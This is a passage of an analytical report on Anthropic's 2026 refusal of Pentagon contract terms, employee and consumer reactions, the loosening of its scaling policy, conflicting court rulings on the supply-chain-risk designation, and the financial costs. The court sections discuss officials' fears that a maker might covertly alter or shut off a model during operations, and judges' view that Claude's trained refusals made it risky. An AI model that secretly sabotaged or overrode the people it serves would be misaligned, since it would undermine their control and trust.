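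Anthropic fits the theory worst if dependence includes everything the government could damage. It refused despite a threat to its customers, suppliers and investors. Axios reported that it had raised more than $60 billion from investors, half of it in February. That half alone was about 150 times the $200 million contract ceiling. The money made refusal affordable, but OpenAI and Google could also have afforded to lose a contract of that size.

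Even if the one lab that refused had been the least dependent on government contracts, that would have been weak evidence that dependence affected the labs' decisions. A lab that refused for unrelated reasons would still have a one in four chance of being the least dependent.

The labs also faced somewhat different choices. The Pentagon was threatening to penalize Anthropic unless it gave up existing limits, while offering the others new classified work. The labs' answers were also not independent of one another. xAI signed before the government punished Anthropic, although the threat was already public. OpenAI announced its deal hours after the punishment, and Google had two months to watch the consequences. Google's managers might have refused in January and accepted in April even if the company's accounts were the same.

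The beliefs of the people in charge probably mattered more than the companies' finances. Elon Musk had attacked Anthropic and OpenAI as "woke" for their approach to safety, so xAI had little reason to resist. Former OpenAI employees who worried about safety had founded Anthropic, and the company told the Pentagon that removing the two limits would "erode the very purpose" for which they founded it. Google had dropped its ban on weapons a year earlier.

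Amodei wrote that Anthropic had already given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. That is more than the Pentagon agreement could have paid, and it suggests that Anthropic's managers will accept a substantial loss for a principle. It is weaker evidence that they would defy Washington, because American officials presumably welcomed the cutoff.

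### How employees responded

Staff at the other labs urged their employers to side with Anthropic. More than 100 Google AI employees wrote to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, asking for the same red lines, according to a New York Times report cited by The Decoder. An open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", asked the leaders of Google and OpenAI to refuse the Pentagon's demands together. It had more than 200 signatures on 27 February, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026).

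*Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026) reports that nearly 900 employees of the two companies had signed by 10 March. More than 30, including Dean, had also filed a brief in a personal capacity supporting Anthropic's lawsuit. In it, they argued that punishing a leading American lab would damage the country's AI industry. A researcher could sign the brief and still think Anthropic had been wrong to refuse.

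One senior OpenAI employee, Caitlin Kalinowski, resigned over the Pentagon deal. She had led hardware and robotics there since November 2024. She said surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation "are lines that deserved more deliberation than they got". Her complaint was partly about speed, and OpenAI settled the deal within hours of telling its staff.

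Google's employees protested again in April. More than 560 published a letter opposing the classified agreement hours before news of it broke, according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*. Google kept the agreement, though the number of signatories later reached about a thousand, according to one anonymous researcher at Google DeepMind, the company's AI lab, quoted by Fortune (2026).

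Similar protests ended Google's work on Project Maven in 2018, but thousands of employees signed that year's petition and several resigned, according to Fortune. Google has also made it harder for staff to organise. One person told Fortune that after Maven the company closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network.

Employees may have had more influence at Anthropic, where managers already favoured what they were pushing for. A source told Axios that some of the company's engineers were uneasy about working with the Pentagon at all. Defence officials thought Amodei's statement of 26 February was partly a signal to those engineers and to sympathetic ones at rival labs. If so, Anthropic depended on both its staff and its customers, who wanted opposite things.

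### How consumers responded

The best data on consumers comes from Sensor Tower, a company that estimates how people use apps. Using its data, Lee (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* that the number of Americans removing ChatGPT from their phones rose 295 per cent on 28 February from the previous day. From then until 3 March, daily removals averaged three times their level over the previous 30 days. One-star reviews rose nearly ninefold on the first day.

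The damage to OpenAI was smaller than these percentages suggest. Sensor Tower did not publish the number of removals, so a large percentage increase may have meant few additional removals. ChatGPT's daily American users fell by 13 per cent on Saturday 28 February and another 5 per cent on Sunday, but they were only about 2 per cent below the previous week's level, so most of the fall was probably the usual weekend drop.

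Claude gained users at the same time. Its American downloads rose by 37 per cent on 27 February and 51 per cent on 28 February, doubling in two days. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) reported that Claude became the most downloaded app in the country on 28 February. On 2 March it had more American downloads than ChatGPT for the first time.

The dispute was probably not the only cause of Claude's rise in Apple's American app store. Claude was 124th on 28 January and had made most of its climb by 22 February, two days before the ultimatum. But the last places are the hardest to gain, and the sharp rise in downloads coincided with Anthropic's refusal. Even after that rise, ChatGPT's mobile audience was about 60 times as large as Claude's.

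Consumers can still give a lab a reason to resist a government. OpenAI announced its stronger wording on surveillance on 2 March, while people were deleting its app. The criticism may well have encouraged OpenAI to ask for that wording, and perhaps the Pentagon to agree, since neither wanted the new deal to fail. But consumers can respond only to terms they know about, and Google's agreement is classified.

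### Anthropic's change to its own safety policy

On 24 February, the day of Hegseth's ultimatum, Anthropic also loosened its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for handling dangerous model abilities. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic had originally promised to pause developing and deploying more capable models if it could not first put adequate protections in place. The new version removed that promise.

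In its place, Anthropic separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. It bound itself less tightly than before, publishing safety goals that it describes as public targets rather than "hard commitments". It also became more open about its safety work, promising a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, with outside experts reviewing the reports in some circumstances.

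Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* connected the change to the Pentagon's pressure and pointed out that both became news on the same day. Duffy and Eadicicco's *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise* cited an anonymous source who said the two were unrelated. The source may have had an interest in protecting Anthropic.

There are better reasons to doubt a direct link. Anthropic published the policy with a detailed plan and a first risk report, which it could hardly have written in response to a threat made that day. The talks had been going on for months, so earlier pressure could in principle have played a part. But the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to lift limits on how the military used Claude, and the Responsible Scaling Policy does not contain those limits, so weakening it gave the Pentagon nothing it is known to have asked for. Two days later Anthropic refused to lift the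 limits on military use, with much more serious consequences for the company.

Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons. Its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but longer studies had not shown that it was high. A single company might also be unable to achieve the protections for the most capable models. Anthropic cited a report by RAND, a research organisation, which found that protecting a model against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community.

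Competition was another reason. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that it made little sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". His argument resembles the one for accepting military work once a rival has done so.

Anthropic also blamed an "anti-regulatory political climate". The government may therefore have influenced the policy by declining to regulate AI, even if it had no influence as a customer. A lab that sold nothing to the Pentagon would still face many of the pressures on its safety rules. In the same week, Anthropic kept two limits that its government customer wanted removed. It also gave up a promise, though that customer is not known to have mentioned it.

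## What the courts found about the government's motives

Anthropic sued in two courts, and the judges in both had to consider why the government had punished it. The courts ruled a month apart on largely the same events and disagreed about the motive. If officials acted because Anthropic criticised them, other labs have reason to fear publishing safety decisions that the Pentagon dislikes. If officials acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, labs can criticise the government more freely but have reason to fear putting limits on their products.

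### The three penalties

President Trump's order permanently barred federal agencies from using Claude. Ending the Pentagon's contract would have affected one department, but the order also covered agencies with no part in national security, so an arts agency could not have used Claude to design its website. Agencies responded quickly. Internal State Department messages included an instruction to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP", and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused the next day to authorise a Claude model.

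Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic went further, because it covered trade between private companies that was unrelated to the government. The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute authorised it. They asked the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California to assume that Hegseth could not have meant what he wrote, but he never withdrew the ban. The court noted that the Pentagon could have enforced it by quietly declining to hire contractors who ignored it.

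The formal designation was narrower than either of these orders, but it went beyond ending a contract by barring Anthropic from future work on the systems it covered, including as a subcontractor. Hegseth issued it under two laws. One, from 2010, lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from national security systems, such as those that control weapons. The other, from 2018, gives agency heads a similar power over information technology. Both require a finding that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available.

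The 2018 law sends challenges straight to a federal appeals court in Washington, as the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) explains. Anthropic therefore filed one case there and another in California.

| Penalty | Who had to stop dealing with Anthropic | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| President's order | Every federal agency, permanently | California: agencies acted unlawfully in carrying it out |
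| Hegseth's ban | Anyone doing business with the military, in all their dealings | California: unlawful |
| Designation under the 2010 law | The Pentagon and its contractors, for national security systems | California: unlawful |
| Designation under the 2018 law | The Pentagon and its contractors, for the Pentagon's information systems | D.C. Circuit: lawful |

### The California court's test for retaliation

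Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the penalties on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. Her main finding was that the government had violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech. To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that its speech was protected, that the government's response would deter "a person of ordinary firmness" from continuing to speak, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response.

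Most of the speech at issue was Amodei's, including his January essay and his statement of 26 February. The government argued that nothing said in connection with a contract negotiation could be protected speech. Lin disagreed, citing a 2018 Supreme Court ruling that bargaining between a government and a union can raise matters of great public concern. Anthropic had been discussing how far the government should be able to use frontier AI, which concerns many people besides the two parties.

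The government did not dispute that its response would deter an ordinary speaker. Anthropic kept speaking, but that did not matter, because the test is what an ordinary speaker would do in its position.

Lin relied heavily on the officials' own words to judge their motives. Hegseth accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and both he and Trump accused it of trying to "strong-arm" the Pentagon. Lin took "strong-arm" to mean public pressure, because the private talks had been respectful. But the posts also support the reading that the officials were objecting to Anthropic's position on the contract, since Trump complained that the company wanted the Pentagon to obey its terms of service, and Hegseth complained that it wanted a veto over operations.

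An internal memorandum is better evidence that Anthropic's speech mattered to the designation. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, wrote the four-page document, which contains the whole official justification. His reasons included Anthropic's contract terms and its alleged demand for a role in approving operations. They also included his claims that the company had used the talks for its own public relations and had behaved in "an increasingly hostile manner through the press".

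### Whether the government acted on the contract or on speech

Once Anthropic had made its case, the government had to show that it would have imposed the same penalties without the speech. Its lawyers said the Pentagon would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the contract term without speaking publicly. They pointed out that Amodei had campaigned for AI safety for years and that the penalties came only after the refusal.

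This argument has some force. In his ultimatum, Hegseth demanded that Anthropic accept a contract term and did not ask it to be quiet. OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's terms and then publicly criticised the blacklisting of Anthropic, with no sign that the Pentagon punished it. The best comparison would be a lab that refused the same term without commenting publicly, but no lab did so.

Lin rejected the argument partly because the government had said in another filing that it feared Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever the contract allowed. Lin concluded that Anthropic could not have avoided the penalties by accepting the Pentagon's terms. That seems doubtful, since Hegseth had threatened the designation only if Anthropic refused. But that condition also undermines the government's fear of sabotage, because a company planning sabotage could have signed the contract and done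 it anyway.

Lin also considered the two sides' earlier dealings. Anthropic's limits had been in place for two years, during which the Pentagon gave the company a security clearance and customers praised Claude. Nothing in the record suggested that officials distrusted Anthropic until the dispute reached the press. Lin noted that the penalties came a day after Amodei's public refusal. That timing is weak evidence of motive, because Hegseth had set the deadline before Amodei published his statement.

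Michael's "very close" email to Amodei, sent the day after Hegseth signed the designation, became important evidence. Two days before the email, Michael had written a memorandum calling Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat". The government said that officials who wanted to punish a critic would not have kept negotiating. Lin thought officials were pursuing a deal in private while punishing Anthropic in public, and might well have signed one once the punishment was over.

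The email is strong evidence that Michael did not expect sabotage, since he was trying to buy more of Anthropic's product. It is weaker evidence that he wanted to punish speech, because an official using the designation to force Anthropic to accept a contract term could have sent the same email. Using the designation that way would be a clear case of a customer using a lab's dependence against its safety rules, even if officials did not care what Amodei said in public.

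But pressure over a contract does not easily explain why the president permanently barred Anthropic from agencies that had no part in the talks, or why officials announced the penalties on social media before doing the required paperwork. Lin thought these actions made sense only as an attempt to make an example of a critic. Officials may also have wanted to show other labs what happens to a supplier that refuses a contract term. The two motives are hard to separate because Anthropic explained its refusal in public.

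### When the government may weigh a contractor's speech

American law gives the government more freedom to respond to speech by people who work for it than to speech by others. In *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968), a school board had dismissed a teacher for criticising it in a letter to a newspaper. The Supreme Court ruled for the teacher, but said courts should weigh a public employee's right to speak against the government's need to run its services well. *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996) extended this rule to independent contractors, in a case about a rubbish hauler who had criticised county officials.

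Under this rule, an agency could probably drop a security firm whose director kept describing the agency's alarm system in interviews, even though the government could not fine an ordinary citizen for criticising the agency. The Pentagon would therefore have had an easier case if the rule applied to Anthropic.

Lin held that the rule did not apply because it covers only what the government does as an employer or customer, such as ending a contract or declining to award one. When officials bar a company from every agency and tell private firms not to trade with it, they are using the state's power over the public. The government's lawyer conceded at the hearing that actions other than keeping or ending contracts fall outside the rule.

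She also held that Anthropic would have won under the rule. It had spoken about a matter of public concern, and the government's interest in preventing sabotage did not outweigh Anthropic's right to speak. Officials had no specific reason to think Anthropic would interfere with its models, and the penalties went far beyond what that risk could justify. Their conduct also contradicted their stated fear of sabotage. Hegseth had considered compelling Anthropic to supply Claude, and by April the White House was discussing how to work with the company on Mythos, a new model that Anthropic was offering for cyber defence.

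This second holding could allow the ruling to stand even if a higher court decides that the contractor rule applies. But the holding depends largely on how broad the penalties were. If the Pentagon had only declined to renew its agreement, the balance might well have favoured the government. When Lin asked the government's lawyer whether officials could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president, the lawyer would not answer yes or no. Lin wrote that the law already forbids it.

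### Why the California court rejected the security case

The 2010 law defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system or "maliciously introduce unwanted function". Lin held that the definition refers to covert acts, whereas Anthropic had stated its limits openly. The government had also conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque, so the only difference left was that officials did not trust Anthropic.

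The Pentagon had not followed its own procedure either. Its rules require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote this one instead, while he was negotiating the contract. He finished it one business day after Hegseth publicly ordered the designation. Hegseth then stated that no less intrusive measure would work, but he did not discuss any. Anthropic had no chance to respond beforehand, and Lin held that this violated its right to due process.

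The government's explanation also changed during the case. On 17 March Michael told the court that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off during a military operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he dropped this claim and discussed only the risk in new versions of the model. He may have learned more about how Anthropic delivers Claude Gov, but he could have asked the company before Hegseth designated it.

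Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argued that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when a supplier it relies on "reserves control over lawful military uses" of its technology. Joel Thayer works at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, and had filed a brief supporting the government. His concern applies whether or not Anthropic is an enemy, and the judges who ruled for the government in Washington had a similar concern.

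### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

In April, a D.C. Circuit panel of Judges Karen Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao refused to suspend the designation while it considered Anthropic's challenge, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The judges weighed what they called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the danger of judges managing the Pentagon's AI supply during a war. On 25 September the same panel ruled 2–1 for the government. Katsas wrote the opinion and Rao joined it.

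The 2018 law's broader wording helped the government. It covers the risk that "any person", not just an adversary, may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation to disrupt or manipulate its use. The Pentagon therefore did not have to show that Anthropic was hostile to the country.

The D.C. Circuit majority found that the Pentagon had "ample support" for its view that Claude posed such a risk. Anthropic admits that it trains Claude to refuse some tasks, such as helping to make biological or nuclear weapons. It also trains the model on a written constitution, which includes values such as privacy and political freedom. The court wrote that Anthropic's restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. It added that a dispute over whether the contract barred using Claude in a military operation abroad had left the Pentagon unsure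 that the model would perform as needed.

This reasoning avoids the weakest part of the government's case in California. If a model refuses an order during a battle, soldiers are in the same danger whether its maker acted from malice or conscience. Nor does it matter that Anthropic cannot alter Claude after delivery, because Claude is trained before then. At the oral argument in May, Katsas worried that Claude was "still unpredictable" and Rao called it a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But both descriptions fit every frontier model, including those the Pentagon bought instead.

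The majority also rejected Anthropic's constitutional claims. It held that the Pentagon had told the company promptly about the exclusion and had then given it a fair chance to object. The 2018 law allows late notice when national security is urgent. On free speech, the majority held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not for supporting more regulation of AI.

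The two courts described some of the same events differently. Of the refused prompts, Lin discussed only those at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which involved the commercial version of Claude. She also noted Amodei's assurance to the Pentagon about the military operation, whereas the D.C. Circuit's majority gave more weight to the doubt the episode had created.

Differences between the cases explain part of the disagreement. Lin's clearest evidence of punishment was the president's order and the ban on contractors' dealings, and the Washington court was not reviewing either. Lin also focused on Anthropic's public criticism during the talks, whereas the majority's summary of its free-speech holding mentions the company's support for regulation. The courts can reasonably differ on what the two laws allow, but their conclusions about Hegseth's motives are much harder to reconcile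 because he made both designations on the same day after the same dispute.

### Judge Henderson's dissent

Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic met the 2018 law's definition of a supply chain risk, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the oral argument, she had said, "For the life of me, I do not see any evidence of maliciousness", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). She called the designation "a spectacular overreach". Law&Crime reported that she had referred to the statute's wording, including "sabotage" and "maliciously".

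Whether an official can designate a supplier a risk depends largely on how the phrase "otherwise manipulate" is read. On its own, "manipulate" could describe almost anything a supplier does to shape how its product works, but next to "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", it suggests wrongdoing. Suppose a company sells the army an accounting program that refuses to delete payment records. On the broad reading, an official could say that the company had manipulated how the program works and designate it a risk. The narrow reading would not allow this just because the program has a feature the army may not like.

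The words "any person" support the broad reading, since Congress could have limited them to adversaries, as it did in the 2010 law. But if no bad intent is necessary, it is hard to see why Congress included the word "maliciously". Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling and argued that Congress's own statements show it had different threats in mind.

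The majority's reasoning could also affect labs that accept the Pentagon's contract terms. The majority counted Claude's training against Anthropic, and other labs also train their models to refuse dangerous requests. OpenAI's agreement lets it run its own filters, which might block something a commander wants. A future defence secretary could argue that those filters make OpenAI a supply chain risk too, although that argument would be harder to defend because the Pentagon agreed to them. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, warned in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling creates more uncertainty for contractors.

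On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues in its petition that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Anthropic also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required, and that the ruling conflicts with Lin's.

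On 20 November, while the petition was still pending, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case. He pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Three cases are limited evidence for a forecast, and the panel's ruling stands while the petition is pending.

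### Evidence of a chilling effect

Several trade associations of government contractors told the California court that the penalties had led to "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen, workflows thrown into disarray". Their members feared that the government could do the same to them without any findings or process. In a separate brief, 38 employees of AI companies said the penalties threatened to "chill open deliberation" among the people who best understand the technology. Anthropic said that more than 100 business customers had contacted it with fears and doubts about associating with it.

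Most of this evidence is about trade. A contractor that removes Claude to protect its Pentagon business has lost a useful tool, but it may not have kept quiet about anything. Its decision can still affect speech indirectly, because a lab that sees a rival lose customers may become more careful about what it says. The 38 employees wrote about speech directly, but they warned of this effect without documenting it. Cases of self-censorship would be hard to find, since someone who is afraid to criticise the government is unlikely to say so in a public court filing.

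Statements made in litigation should be read with caution. Outside groups submit these briefs to persuade a judge, generally without swearing to them or facing cross-examination, and a trade association's claims about unnamed members are hard for others to check. Anthropic's witnesses gave formal declarations, but the company had an interest in describing serious harm. The government's failure to dispute the point about deterrence proves little, because it may have expected to win on motive.

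The government conceded that no law authorised Hegseth's ban, though it gained nothing by doing so. Admissions that hurt the side making them are usually more reliable. Michael's email is similarly useful because he wrote it to close a deal, not to win a lawsuit.

The court filings also contain some evidence against a general chilling effect. The D.C. Circuit's opinion lists 15 outside briefs for Anthropic and one for the government. Many people were willing to oppose the Pentagon in public, including retired military officers, former judges and Catholic theologians. But no rival frontier lab filed a brief in its own name. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed one in their personal capacities, and four trade associations filed another. The labs may have feared the government or not wanted to help a competitor.

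### What the government may still do

Neither ruling requires the Pentagon to buy from Anthropic. Lin wrote that the department is "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice", and her ruling still lets agencies end their contracts lawfully. If Hegseth had let Anthropic's agreement lapse and bought from OpenAI, Anthropic would have had little to sue over. In the model of retaliation described earlier, courts can reduce the wider loss, L, but they generally cannot restore a lab's profit from the contract, g.

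Under the *Umbehr* rule, a government may not be able to end a contract because the supplier criticized it, but the supplier has to prove that motive. Hegseth and Trump made the motive easier to prove by insulting Anthropic when they announced the penalties. A more careful official could write that the department's requirements had changed, and a lab that had just published an embarrassing safety report would struggle to prove that the report was the real reason.

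The law also has limited power over how contractors react. In the California case, government lawyers said that contractors could keep using Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. The designation made under the 2010 law even allowed them to use it as a general tool for writing national security software, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, a briefing by the law firm Wiley. The designation still in force blocks them from using Claude on defence contracts, MeriTalk reported in April.

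After the September ruling, lawyers at the firm Blank Rome suggested that contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. For a contractor with a large Pentagon business, this may be cheaper than working out where Claude is still allowed. Anthropic could then lose some of the customers it would have lost under Hegseth's unlawful ban, and no court could order them to return.

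## What refusal cost, and what other pressure governments can apply

In March 2026, before any court had ruled, Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, estimated what the government's penalties could cost the company. Anthropic's revenue has since grown so fast that it is hard to tell from its accounts whether he was right. In June the government also disrupted Anthropic's business with export controls, which it can impose even on a lab that doesn't sell to the government.

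### What Anthropic expected to lose

Rao gave his estimates in a court declaration, which The Times of India printed at length in *Anthropic takes US government to court*. The estimates depended on how customers understood the ban. Hundreds of millions of dollars of Anthropic's 2026 revenue were at risk if customers thought the ban covered only their work for the Pentagon, and much more if they thought they could lose their government contracts over any dealings with Anthropic. Rao expected defence contractors and others that rely on Pentagon money to be the most likely to take this broader view, and he estimated that revenue from them could fall by 50 to 100 per cent. After allowing for how likely each customer was to read the ban broadly, he put the possible loss across the whole company at "multiple billions of dollars".

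A loss of $3 billion, for example, would have been about 16 per cent of Anthropic's annual revenue at its first-quarter 2026 pace. BGR's *Anthropic Rejected The Pentagon's Surveillance Push* gave a figure of $5 billion, citing court documents. That may be a misreading, since Rao gave the same number for Anthropic's total revenue since it began selling its models.

Anthropic's chief executive sounded much calmer than Rao. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote on 5 March that the designation did not affect the vast majority of customers, because it covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. Anthropic sued four days later. The two statements are compatible, since Amodei was describing what the designation required and Rao was describing what frightened customers might do. But each also had a reason for the tone they took, because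 Amodei had to reassure customers and Rao had to persuade a judge that the harm was urgent.

Anthropic also stood to lose its own sales to government. It told the California court that it had expected public-sector customers to bring in several hundred million dollars in 2026 and billions within five years. Unnamed insiders told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that Anthropic could lose tens of billions of dollars in direct and indirect contracts over the coming years. If these forecasts were roughly right, most of the cost of refusing would come after 2026.

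### The feared loss of investors and computing power

Rao's greater worry was that losing customers would lead to other losses. Anthropic could not pay for its computing power from sales alone. It had spent more than $10 billion training and running its models but had earned a little over $5 billion, and it had raised more than $60 billion from investors. It had also bought computing infrastructure on long-term credit, which it could get only if its lenders and suppliers believed it would pay.

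If enough customers left, investors might refuse to put in more money. Anthropic would then have less computing power, its next model would be worse, and more customers would leave. Rao thought this process would be "almost impossible to reverse" once it began.

A major investor told Rao that, over the weekend after the president's and Hegseth's announcements, the Pentagon had contacted several of the investor's portfolio companies about their use of Claude. This suggests that officials were pressuring private firms before the formal designation, although the account reached the court through Rao, who heard it from the investor, who heard it from the companies. Another investor spoke to Fortune (2026) about the dispute but asked not to be named for fear of harm to their business.

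The investors stayed, however. By October Anthropic had raised $141 billion in total, according to Mowshowitz, about $80 billion more than Rao's figure in March. Around the time of the export controls, DW reported that bankers expected the company's stock-market listing to raise $30 billion to $60 billion. In November investors bought about $93.5 billion of shares. Anthropic also kept signing large contracts for computing power.

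### Customers who hesitated or left

At a hearing on 10 March, Anthropic's lawyer, Michael Mongan, described three of the more than 100 business customers that had contacted the company with doubts. A financial services company had paused talks over a $50 million contract. A pharmaceutical company wanted to shorten its contract by ten months. A financial technology company had cut a $10 million contract to $5 million and "explicitly tied" the cut to Anthropic's trouble with the government, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Tells Judge Billions at Stake If US Shuns AI Tool*.

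None of these customers is an obvious defence contractor, so some seem to have read the ban broadly, or to have preferred a supplier that was not in a fight with the president. But the only definite loss among them is $5 million, and Mongan presumably chose examples that would impress the judge. Anthropic's partner with the multi-million-dollar contract, mentioned earlier, replaced Claude on one Food and Drug Administration contract, so Anthropic may have kept the rest of that partner's business. Anthropic also told the court that customers had delayed deals worth hundreds of millions of dollars. A delayed deal may still go ahead, and the later revenue figures suggest that many did.

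Customers also had to consider what the government might do next. When Mongan asked for a promise that the government would take no further action against Anthropic before the next hearing, a Justice Department lawyer said he was "not prepared to offer any commitments". A cautious customer might wait for the dispute to end, whatever the existing ban covered.

### Why growth does not show that refusal was free

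Anthropic's revenue was $4.731 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $11.555 billion in the second and $16.956 billion in the third. This growth doesn't show that defying the Pentagon cost the company nothing, because revenue could have been even higher without the dispute. The table compares Anthropic's actual revenue with what it would have earned without the dispute, supposing that the dispute cost it $3 billion in 2026, spread evenly over the last three quarters of the year.

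| Quarter of 2026 | Actual revenue | Growth on the previous quarter | Revenue without the supposed loss | Growth on the previous quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | $4.731 billion | | $4.731 billion | |
| April to June | $11.555 billion | 144% | $12.555 billion | 165% |
| July to September | $16.956 billion | 47% | $17.956 billion | 43% |

Anthropic's revenue would look impressive whether or not the dispute lost it $3 billion, because businesses were buying far more AI in 2026 than the year before. Nobody knows how much of that spending Anthropic would have won if it had accepted the Pentagon's terms. The third-quarter slowdown in growth that Mowshowitz noted is not good evidence that the dispute hurt the company, since few companies can more than double their revenue every quarter.

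The courts also prevented what Rao feared most. His higher estimate assumed that the penalties would stand, but Judge Lin suspended them on 26 March. She delayed her order by seven days so that the government could appeal, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. The president's order and Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings were therefore in force for about five weeks. A company deciding whether to spend months replacing Claude had good reason to wait for the court's decision, and less reason to switch after the order.

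The designation under the 2018 law stayed in force, and its effect is close to Rao's narrow reading, which he thought would put hundreds of millions of dollars at risk. A loss of $500 million would be about 1 per cent of Anthropic's yearly revenue at its 2026 rate, so his estimate could be right even if no loss is noticeable in the accounts.

Losing a customer may also have cost Anthropic less than the contract was worth. In the third quarter the company spent about $5 billion on short-term computing, which suggests that demand had outgrown the capacity it had planned. If other customers were waiting for the same computing power, Anthropic could sell it to them instead. Refusing may even have brought in some money, since Claude's app gained users during the dispute. Semafor also reported that most of Anthropic's fights with the White House had improved its reputation among the engineers it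 wanted to hire.

Anthropic could estimate the designation's cost much better than outsiders can. It could check whether spending on Claude grew more slowly after February among customers with Pentagon contracts than among similar customers without them. If spending grew at the same rate in both groups, the designation probably cost little. The comparison would miss customers that never signed and the Pentagon's own business, which Anthropic does not expect a court to restore. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) says that the Pentagon "may choose its contractors" and that the company has never challenged this.

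### What rivals gained from the dispute

Anthropic's rivals OpenAI, Google and xAI all reached agreements for the Pentagon's classified systems within about two months. By June, the Pentagon said it had moved most of its AI work off Claude.

Some of this would probably have happened anyway. xAI signed before the government punished Anthropic, and the Pentagon was already pressing OpenAI to move faster. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, said the department's leaders had been alarmed to find themselves so dependent on one software provider (Fortune, 2026). They would have had reason to look for a second supplier even if Anthropic had accepted every term.

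It is harder to show that the rivals gained much money. At the end of March, the recorded commitment under OpenAI's Pentagon agreement was still only about $2.0 million. Access to classified systems may be worth much more later, because a lab has an advantage in competing for larger Pentagon contracts if officers already use its model.

The government did not stop using Anthropic altogether. In April the National Security Agency and NASA began deploying Mythos, Anthropic's model for cyber defence, according to news reports cited by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. This work may have brought in little revenue, because Anthropic had committed substantial resources to securing critical software at no cost to its national security customers. But the deployments showed that parts of the government still wanted Anthropic's best model, which gave the company some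 bargaining power.

### What Anthropic told investors about government hostility

The filing Anthropic published in October covers political and regulatory risks as well as lost sales. The company wrote that its public positions and its executives' statements "have attracted, and may continue to attract, criticism from influential political figures", in a passage Stanciuc quotes. It told investors that it might face investigations, selective enforcement of rules, or worse treatment in contract awards and staff visa decisions. It also mentioned a Federal Trade Commission inquiry and said that its deals with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Broadcom could draw antitrust scrutiny.

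Most of these measures could hurt a lab that had never sold anything to the government. If officials delayed visas for a dozen researchers, for instance, the lab might lose people it could not replace. It would also struggle to prove that the delay was a punishment.

The warnings are weak evidence that the government will do any of this. Companies routinely tell investors that policy changes could hurt them, as Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026) pointed out, and Nolan counted about 94 pages of risks in a filing of roughly 300. But several of the disputes in the filing had already happened. Anthropic did not name President Trump in it, but he had attacked Amodei in a September post, calling him a "perfect little angel".

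Anthropic also told investors that it had backed political groups and spoken publicly on AI policy, and that it expected to continue. This is useful evidence of independence, because managers who hoped to calm the government could easily have promised less. The disclosure also makes it harder for shareholders to complain later that they weren't told. But a company can continue its advocacy in milder words, and its plans for political spending do not show what limits it will keep on its models.

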